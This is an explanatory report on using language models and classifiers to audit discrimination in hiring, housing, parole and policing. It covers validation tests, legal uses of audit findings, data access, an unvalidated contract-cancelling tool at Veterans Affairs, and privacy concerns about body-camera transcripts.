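A placebo kept Vohra and Ravikiran from wrongly concluding that the models had recognized their disguised fairness tests. They had disguised some of the tests by giving the candidates different qualifications as well as different names, then asked the models to choose the purpose of each request from a list. The models chose a fairness test for 70% of the disguised requests, but also for 74% of the placebo requests, in which all the candidates had names of the same race and sex. The list had suggested the answer. When the researchers asked an open question instead, the models mentioned fairness or bias for only 2% of the disguised requests.

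A planted difference is most useful when an audit finds nothing. None of Vohra and Ravikiran's 36 main comparisons showed a significant gap after correction for the number of tests. To learn whether they could have detected one, they added disparities of known size to the medical rankings. Their analysis recovered a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.10 as 0.08, but the margin of error for the smaller one included zero. The gaps that an earlier study had reported were smaller than 0.10, so this check alone could not rule them out. The team collected more data to rule out gaps of that size in hiring.

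An auditor of police recordings could test the classifier by adding a rude remark to 200 respectful transcripts from each group. If the classifier detects the remark more often in one group, its error rates differ by group.

Repeating an audit with new prompts can create new artifacts. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared the same applications, rewording the instructions changed Black candidates' scores relative to white candidates' scores by 0.01 points. Before that comparison, rewording had seemed to lower Black candidates' relative scores by 0.32 points, but the Black names in that part of the experiment happened to be on weaker applications. Being listed first raised a candidate by 0.11 places, about as large as any effect they measured for race or sex. An auditor who always listed the white candidate first could easily mistake this for racial bias.

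### Models trained on dated or local text

To study the attitudes of a 1920s court, an auditor would want a model trained on nothing written later. Talkie is a language model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English published before 1930. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) explain in *Time Machine Experiments* that telling a modern model to act as if it were 1930 does not reliably remove what it has learned about later events. Ludwig and colleagues cite an example in which researchers had Llama 2 predict companies' risks from late-2019 earnings calls, and it mentioned Covid-19 in over a quarter of cases.

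*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a way to check a cutoff. A model's surprise at a text is higher when it gives the text a lower probability:

surprise = −log(probability)

Historical models assigned lower probabilities to descriptions of events after their training cutoff than to descriptions of earlier events, while a modern model's probabilities stayed fairly level. Yakura and colleagues add that later information can also enter through prompts, search tools or safety filters, so researchers need to test the whole system, not just the original model.

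Even with a sound cutoff, the model reflects the views of people who wrote and whose writing survived, not those of everyone alive at the time. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), for example, presents a model of Classical Chinese that reproduces its sources' views on gender, ethnicity and social rank. *Chronologic* (2026) warns that the written record is a biased sample of how people behaved, and that students who ask a model to speak for the past can't easily tell an accurate answer from a caricature.

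Yakura and colleagues agree that talking to a historical model does not establish what people believed at the time, but it can still be persuasive. They had 121 people chat with Talkie, one such model, and guess its moral verdicts. Participants also rated how much the public of 100 years ago valued being kind and honest, and their average rating fell from 5.5 out of 7 before the session to 4.7 afterwards. The rating hardly changed among people who used a modern model. An auditor who lets the public question a simulated official should expect the conversations to change minds too, even if the simulation is inaccurate.

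A single institution may not have enough text to train a model from scratch. At 250 words a page, even Hong's five million pages of parole transcripts come to 1.25 billion words, less than 1% of what Talkie learned from. Word embeddings need less text, but van Loon and colleagues still thought the roughly 615,000 tweets from a typical metropolitan area were too few for a separate model, so they started from a shared one. Name frequency still affected their scores, even though they used local text.

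### Checking a score against a field experiment

In *Does Ageist Language in Job Ads Predict Age Discrimination in Hiring?*, Burn, Button and colleagues (2022) used an AI measure of language to test whether employers whose job ads used language related to age stereotypes were more likely to pass over older applicants. They analyzed 11,420 ads from an earlier experiment, in which three of the team had sent 40,223 applications from fictitious people aged about 30, 50 or 65 to 13,371 jobs in 12 American cities.

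The team used a word2vec embedding trained on Wikipedia to calculate the cosine similarity between every three-word phrase in an ad and each of 14 stereotypes, such as physical ability and memory. The ad's score for a stereotype was the 95th percentile of these similarities, so a few strongly related phrases could raise it. The team took the stereotypes from earlier psychological research and set the main scoring method before comparing the scores with callbacks, so they couldn't choose phrases that happened to fit the results.

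The clearest results were for men aged about 50. When these men applied for janitor jobs, employers called only the younger applicant in 9.6% of cases. That figure was 3.8 points higher when the ad's score for physical ability was one standard deviation above average.

The team tested 14 stereotypes in ten combinations of age, sex and occupation, for a total of 140 relationships. About seven would look significant by chance, and the team found 16. They count 13 of these as consistent with the psychological research. Two of the 13, for personality and productivity, could hardly have contradicted it, because earlier studies had found both positive and negative stereotypes. None of the results for women remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. The results therefore give the measure modest support, almost all of it for men.

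The outcome was also noisy. Employers called only the younger applicant in 11% of comparisons and only the older one in 7%. If the 7% is mostly chance, a similar share of the 11% probably is too, and no measure of stereotypes could predict that part.

A score can pass this kind of check and still be misleading. Retail employers whose ads scored high for "memory" discriminated more against men of about 50, as the stereotype of forgetful older workers would suggest. But Wikipedia often mentions "computer memory", so an ad that mentioned computers could get a high score. Burn and colleagues acknowledge that the result may really be about technology. The field experiment could not reveal this because the score did predict callbacks, so someone had to examine the phrases behind the score.

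The study also compares employers with each other, but each ad received only three applications, far too few to validate any one employer's score.

An AI score should also do better than simpler measures. *Perceived warmth and competence predict callback rates* (Gallo, Hausladen and colleagues, 2024) found that ordinary impressions of applicants' warmth and competence can predict the results of North American correspondence studies.

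### A worked example: a housing agency's replies

Suppose a city housing agency uses email to answer questions about its waiting list. Over two years, it has sent 12,000 replies to white applicants and 12,000 to Black applicants. Staff can see each applicant's name and race on screen.

Counting replies alone could miss unequal treatment. *Subtle Discrimination in the Rental Housing Market* (Hanson, Hawley and Taylor, 2011) found that landlords who answered email enquiries replied faster, at greater length and more politely to white names than to Black ones. Their replies to white names also more often described the home and invited further contact.

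Before looking at any results, the auditor writes down the claim that staff answer similar questions less helpfully when they know the applicant is Black. The claim covers the staff's conduct, not their beliefs.

A reply counts as helpful if it answers the question, lists any documents needed and explains what to do next. A language model with fixed weights reads each question and reply, with names and greetings removed, and labels the reply helpful or unhelpful. It rates 70% of the replies to white applicants as helpful and 62% of those to Black applicants, a gap of 8 percentage points.

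**The tests.** The auditor decides in advance which results would count against the claim.

| Test | Result | What would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **Permute the race labels 1,000 times** | No gap above 2 points | Gaps of 8 points are common |
| **Remove essential information from 200 helpful replies per group** | The model catches 83% for white applicants and 90% for Black applicants | The model is much stricter with replies to Black applicants |
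| **Use three other models and four prompts** | Gaps of 4 to 10 points | The gap changes direction |
| **Have people label 600 random replies per group** | Corrected gap of 5 points | The margin of error includes zero |
| **Compare similar questions** | Corrected gap of 4.5 points | The gap disappears |
| **Compare waiting times** | Black applicants wait half a day longer | No difference, which would weaken the claim but not refute it |

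The second test shows that the model is somewhat stricter with replies to Black applicants. Judged against the human labels, its errors for white applicants cancel out. Among 600 replies to Black applicants, it missed 39 helpful ones and wrongly accepted 21 unhelpful ones, so its estimate of the helpful-reply rate is 3 points too low. Correcting this leaves a gap of 5 points between the two groups, with a margin of error of about 3.6 points.

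The auditor still needs a field experiment, because the real questions may differ in ways the comparison missed. An experiment using invented enquiries would need about 2,750 emails to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gap. A single agency receiving that many would probably notice, and real applicants would wait longer.

With the agency's cooperation, the auditor can instead hide the name and race from staff for a random half of the next year's 12,000 real enquiries. The model then gives these results:

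| | White applicants | Black applicants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Name and race visible** | 70% | 62% | 8 points |
| **Name and race hidden** | 70% | 66% | 4 points |

Hiding the applicant's identity cuts the measured gap by 4 points, with a margin of error of about 3.4. Unequal errors in the model can't create this change on their own, because the identities to hide were chosen at random, but they do make it look smaller. The model wrongly rejects 10% of the helpful replies to Black applicants and wrongly accepts 10% of the unhelpful ones, so it detects only four fifths of any improvement. This means the real change is about 5 points. Human labels from the hidden half show no gap, so the 4-point gap that the model still measures there comes from its own errors.

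If the gap had stayed at 8 points with names and race hidden, and the margin of error had been small enough to rule out a meaningful change, the auditor would have to withdraw the claim, even if it had passed every other test. The auditor would still need to check two explanations for the gap. Staff might have guessed applicants' race from their addresses or writing. Or the agency might send questions from mostly Black districts to an overworked office. That could be disparate impact, but it would require a new claim with its own tests.

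## What can courts, agencies and the public do with the findings?

Suppose an audit shows that a housing agency answers Black applicants less helpfully than other applicants. The findings could be used in three ways, each of which needs different evidence. A supervisor could use the auditor's model to choose emails to reread, the city council could use the overall gap to demand changes, and an applicant who lost a home could take the results to court.

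A model that only chooses cases for people to review can be useful even if it is wrong most of the time, as long as it finds more problems than random selection does. A false alarm wastes a few minutes of a reviewer's time. *Stanford Study of NYPD Stop and Frisk Practices*, by the New York police monitor (Denerstein, 2026), suggests using the body-camera classifiers this way.

To show a pattern across an institution, an auditor needs a random sample, human labels for each group and a margin of error, but doesn't need to be right about every case.

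To prove that one person was wronged, an auditor needs evidence about that person's case, because even a certain pattern may say little about it. Let r₁ be the rate of a bad outcome in the disadvantaged group, and r₀ the rate the same people would have faced without the discrimination. If discrimination never helps anyone in the group, the share of their bad outcomes that it caused is

share = (r₁ − r₀) / r₁

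In the experiment by Kline and colleagues, 77.0% of Black-named applicants heard nothing, compared with 74.9% of white-named ones. This gap suggests that just under 3% of the Black-named applicants who heard nothing (2.1 / 77.0) would have heard back if they had had white-sounding names. There is almost no doubt that the employers discriminated, but a rejected Black applicant who sued with only this gap as evidence would almost certainly lose.

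In their body-camera study, Voigt and colleagues suggest that police departments could use patterns in an officer's speech to alert their early intervention programmes, which track officers who may need correction. But the transcription software often couldn't tell who was speaking, so an officer could get a bad score for a colleague's words. An alert would therefore justify watching the officer's recordings, but not disciplining the officer.

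### McCleskey v. Kemp

In 1978 Warren McCleskey, a Black man, helped rob an Atlanta furniture store, and a white police officer was shot dead during the robbery. A jury convicted McCleskey of the murder and sentenced him to death. His appeal relied on the study by David Baldus and his co-workers, which covered more than 2,000 Georgia murder cases. Courts had imposed a death sentence in 11% of the cases with white victims and 1% of those with Black victims. After adjusting for 39 other factors, Baldus estimated that the odds of a death sentence were 4.3 times as high when the victim was white.

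The Supreme Court rejected the appeal in 1987 by five votes to four. Justice Lewis Powell, writing for the majority, assumed the study was statistically sound but required McCleskey to prove that the decision-makers in his own case had acted with a discriminatory purpose. The Court had accepted statistics as evidence of intent in disputes over employment and jury selection. Powell thought death sentences were different because each jury is unique and weighs countless factors, and because the state cannot practically have jurors explain their decisions years later.

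In dissent, Justice William Brennan looked at cases about as serious as McCleskey's, where the death sentence rate was 34% with white victims and 14% with Black victims. By the formula above, 20 / 34, or 59%, of the defendants sentenced to death for killing white people would have been spared if their victims had been Black. That pattern was strong enough to make it likely that race had mattered, but McCleskey lost because the majority wanted proof of purposeful discrimination, which no sentencing rate could supply. Georgia executed him in 1991. After the ruling, Powell told his biographer that he would change his vote.

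Statistics helped to win *Floyd v. City of New York* in 2013. The plaintiffs wanted the court to change how the city's police department worked, so evidence about the whole department was directly relevant. They also had testimony and internal records showing that commanders had pressed for stops and ignored complaints. An auditor who hopes to influence a constitutional case should also look for evidence of how the institution produced the statistical pattern.

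Legislatures can lower the standard of proof. Bell and colleagues cite racial justice acts in Kentucky and North Carolina that responded to *McCleskey*, though North Carolina repealed its act in 2013. California's Racial Justice Act of 2020 lets defendants challenge a conviction or sentence without proving intent. Defendants can instead use statistics showing that prosecutors or courts treated similar defendants of another race more leniently. Programs that extract the facts of thousands of cases could be especially useful there, because a defendant must first find those similar cases.

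### Disparate impact after April 2025

A disparate impact claim doesn't require proof of intent to discriminate, but it does require more than a gap in outcomes between groups. Under federal employment law, the plaintiff must identify a specific practice and show that it causes the gap. The employer can then defend the practice as related to the job and necessary for the business. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refused an alternative that would have served its needs with less harm. Predictive models can help with that last step by estimating how many good employees a different rule would have selected.

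Federal agencies have traditionally used the four-fifths rule as a rule of thumb to decide which gaps deserve attention. A group's selection rate raises concern if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. In Kline and colleagues' experiment, the ratio of contact rates was 23.0 / 25.1, or 92%, so the average gap would pass. But the rule isn't a legal limit, and a court can find a smaller gap unlawful.

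In April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact enforcement low priority and to begin removing regulations that provide for it. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles complaints against employers, then decided that by the end of September it would close those based only on disparate impact. In December the Justice Department repealed its rules barring organisations it funds from practices with a disparate impact. The department's June 2026 memo, which Kim and Eisler describe, continued in this direction.

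Workers and tenants can still bring disparate impact claims under federal employment and housing statutes, which a president can't repeal by executive order. Many states also have laws of their own. Police departments are harder to sue on these grounds. The Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private plaintiffs cannot enforce the disparate impact rules attached to federal funding, so enforcement depended on the government. The 15-point gap in New York frisks that Jung and colleagues found would therefore be difficult to use in a federal lawsuit today. It could still persuade a city council or support a claim under state law.

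### Can a program be a tester?

An audit study can lead to a lawsuit by the testers. In *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), Sylvia Coleman, a Black tester, asked about apartments near Richmond, Virginia. The company repeatedly told her that it had no apartments available, but told a white tester that it had some. The Fair Housing Act forbids telling "any person", because of race, that a home is unavailable when it is available. The Supreme Court held that Coleman could sue even though she had never wanted an apartment, because the law gave her a right to truthful information. The white tester had been told the truth, so he could not sue on that basis.

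The Court also let a fair housing organisation sue because the company's conduct had impaired its counselling work. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), it discouraged broader use of that part of the decision, calling *Havens* an unusual case and holding that an organisation cannot create standing, the right to bring a case, simply by spending money to oppose something. Whether testers can sue under other laws is less settled. A federal appeals court let employment testers sue in 2000, but in 2023 the Supreme Court dismissed a disability tester's case without deciding the question.

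No court appears to have extended *Havens* to software that sends thousands of invented enquiries. The argument for doing so is strongest if a real Black tester uses a program to write to landlords under her own name and receives a false answer, because she has then suffered the same injury as Coleman. An invented applicant has no rights to violate. The person running the program receives false information, but the landlord gives it because of the invented applicant's supposed race, not that person's own. An organisation planning to sue should use automation to find suspicious landlords, then send human testers to them. A real applicant can also use the automated results as supporting evidence.

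Creating fake accounts may break a website's terms of service. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal judge ruled that researchers who created them to test hiring sites for discrimination would not violate the main federal law against computer hacking. A website could still close the accounts or sue for breach of contract.

### Who controls the data

An auditor who works from records instead of testers needs the institution's cooperation or a legal right to the records. Bell and colleagues obtained California's parole transcripts through a public records request, but the prison department refused to provide the candidates' race. Nine months of negotiation ended in a lawsuit, which the researchers won. In Georgia, where the law classifies the parole board's files as "confidential state secrets," they would probably have lost.

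Police footage can be just as hard to get. *How Police Have Undermined the Promise of Body Cameras* (Umansky and Farooq, 2023) reports that departments routinely refuse to release footage, even when officers kill someone.

A researcher who needs an agency's permission has a reason to go easy on it. Bell and colleagues call this danger "researcher capture," by analogy with regulators who grow too close to the industry they oversee. An agency might release only selected data, insist on approving the results or hint that criticism will end the researcher's access. A California parole official asked the team to drop a member whose earlier study had found racial disparities and recommended the parole board's own chief lawyer as a replacement, but the team refused.

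They want stronger public records laws and independent state commissions that collect the data. They also suggest that researchers publish an agency's refusal as a result, and that university ethics boards check proposals for signs of capture. The records laws matter most, because a researcher with a legal right to the data has much less to lose by criticising the agency. Ethics boards exist mainly to protect the people being studied, and many would need new instructions to guard against those people's influence on the research.

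The New York researchers worked under a court order, which gave them more security than an agency's goodwill would have. Elsewhere the team has relied on cooperation. According to UC Davis' *Police search consent requests are often unclear*, two California police departments have given the team full access to 1.3 million videos.

The study was independent of the police but not of the first New York monitor, who commissioned it. *Thirty-First Report of the Independent Monitor* (Denerstein, 2026) also lists one of the study's four authors, Jennifer Eberhardt, as a member of the monitor's team. These ties aren't evidence of bias, but they are a good reason to let researchers with no ties to the monitor or the police test the classifiers on the same footage.

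### New York since April 2026

The monitor's published figures still come from people watching recordings and reading reports. Judge Analisa Torres, who oversees the case, does not appear to have ordered the police to adopt the study's tools.

Help with the human audits would be welcome. *Thirtieth Report* (Denerstein, 2026) describes an audit of 325 recordings from the third quarter of 2025. Reviewers found only 35 stops, and officers had failed to report 10 of them, or 29%. With so few stops, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 15% to 45%, so the apparent improvement from 47% a year earlier is uncertain.

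In October 2026 the monitor corrected for the way her team chooses recordings. The team watches a fixed number from each category, however common the category is. A small invented example shows the effect:

| | Labelled as stops | No label |
|---|---|---|
| **Recordings watched** | 100 | 100 |
| **Stops found** | 100 | 20 |
| **Stops without a report** | 5 | 15 |
| **Recordings in the whole city** | 20,000 | 2,000 |

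In the sample, officers failed to report 20 of 120 stops, or 17%. To estimate the rate for the whole city, the auditor multiplies each category's rates by the category's size, which gives 1,300 unreported stops out of 20,400, or 6%. The same kind of correction lowered New York's rate for 2025 from 26% to 18%. According to the NYPD Monitor, officers failed to report over 5,500 stops that year, and the police, who have acknowledged the problem, are working on a plan.

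This is well below the almost 10,000 that Lau reported, and it makes the researchers' forecasts even less plausible. In an article for Vital City, they expect the top 1% of videos to yield thousands of unreported stops a month, but the monitor's estimate is about 460 a month for the entire city.

Finding more bad stops may change little if NYPD supervisors review them. In the third quarter of 2025, the monitor's team judged 27% of searches unlawful, while the supervisors reviewing them objected to 7%. Voigt and colleagues suggest that supervisors could use the classifier to decide which recordings to watch, but these supervisors approve most of the unlawful searches they review. The department's audit section, which found 18% unlawful, would be a better choice to review them. The NYPD Monitor's *2025 End of Year Report* (2026) adds that training without discipline has not worked.

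Lane (2026), in *NYPD's specialized units conduct unconstitutional stops at higher rate, court monitor finds*, reports that the same audit section failed to audit the citywide Community Response Team for about three years, until March 2026. The monitor examined 603 stops by this and other specialised units and judged 17% unlawful, compared with 6% for other officers. She has told the units to make at least 90% of their stops, frisks and searches lawful by the third quarter of 2026. A police spokesperson said the number of stops had fallen since the lawsuits began, and acknowledged that more work was needed.

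### An untested model at Veterans Affairs

A federal agency has already shown what can go wrong when officials use an AI audit without validating it. In June 2025, Brandon Roberts, Vernal Coleman and Eric Umansky of ProPublica described a tool for finding contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. Sahil Lavingia, an engineer at the Trump administration's cost-cutting office (DOGE), wrote the tool. It looked for waste rather than bias, but an auditor of police officers or judges could easily make the same mistakes.

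The program gave a language model roughly the first 10,000 characters of each contract and asked whether the contract was "munchable," meaning the department could do without it. One test was whether the department's own staff could easily do the work, which a contract's opening pages can't show. The model labelled more than 2,000 contracts munchable. It also valued over 1,000 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000.

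A quick check would have exposed the wrong values. If even one value in ten is wrong, the chance of finding at least one error in a random 50 is

1 − 0.9⁵⁰ = 99.5%

ProPublica found that the department had cancelled at least two dozen of the contracts on the list, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing machine used in cancer research. The department said staff had reviewed the decisions. It is unclear how much the tool influenced each one. Lavingia agreed that the tool had made mistakes and said, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says."

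Human review is the right safeguard for a tool like this only if reviewers have the time and knowledge to overrule it. An agency can test this by including random cases, as Bell and colleagues proposed for parole, without telling reviewers which cases are random. If reviewers cancel random contracts as often as flagged ones, either the tool's choices are no better than chance or the reviewers are cancelling whatever is on the list.

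### Learning the right words

Officers who know that software is checking their language may change what they say without changing what they do. The New York police already have a similar problem with written reports. Lane describes stop reports that repeated stock phrases such as "rectangular bulge" and "nervous manner". Sometimes officers on the same team gave similar accounts of different encounters, and the same supervisor reviewed them.

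The researchers write in their Vital City article that they hope officers who expect review will behave better. This is plausible for consent searches, because the wording is part of the conduct. An officer who learns to ask "Can I search you?" instead of "You don't mind, right?" gives the person a clearer chance to refuse, whatever the officer's motive.

A classifier that reads only transcripts would probably miss a detention in which an officer says "you're free to go" while a colleague blocks the way. If the classifier's list of weighted words is published, officers can see which ones to avoid, but keeping it secret would make the audit harder to trust and might not work for long.

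It is better to publish the list and keep watching a random sample of recordings. Suppose the average stop score for low-level encounters falls by half in a year, but reviewers still find unreported stops in 3% of the random sample. Then officers have changed their words but not their conduct, and the classifier needs retraining on new examples. Random recordings can't reveal stops made with the camera off, and the monitor's audits don't cover those stops because nobody can estimate how many there are.

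### Surveillance of the public

Body cameras also record people who have nothing to do with the encounter. Their conversations stay private in practice as long as nobody watches the footage, but once software has transcribed it, anyone with access can search millions of recordings for a name or a remark. The Policing Project's *Rethinking Response Part Two* recommends clear rules against using tools bought for accountability to watch the public. It also recommends that software remove personal details before human reviewers see the material.

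The researchers point out in Vital City that the footage already exists and that nearly 90% of the public approves of body cameras. But people who approve of cameras as a check on the police haven't necessarily agreed to a searchable archive of what civilians say. The audit can also expose the people it is meant to protect, since a recording of an unlawful search may show what the officer found.

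Whoever holds the transcripts could misuse them, so a monitor or court should keep them instead of the police. The auditor could give the department only the recordings that need a response and delete the other transcripts after a fixed period. The auditor can delete names and addresses early, but comparing groups requires each person's race and often their neighbourhood. These details can be stored in a separate file under a case number, so that reviewers don't see them and the police cannot search the transcripts by person.
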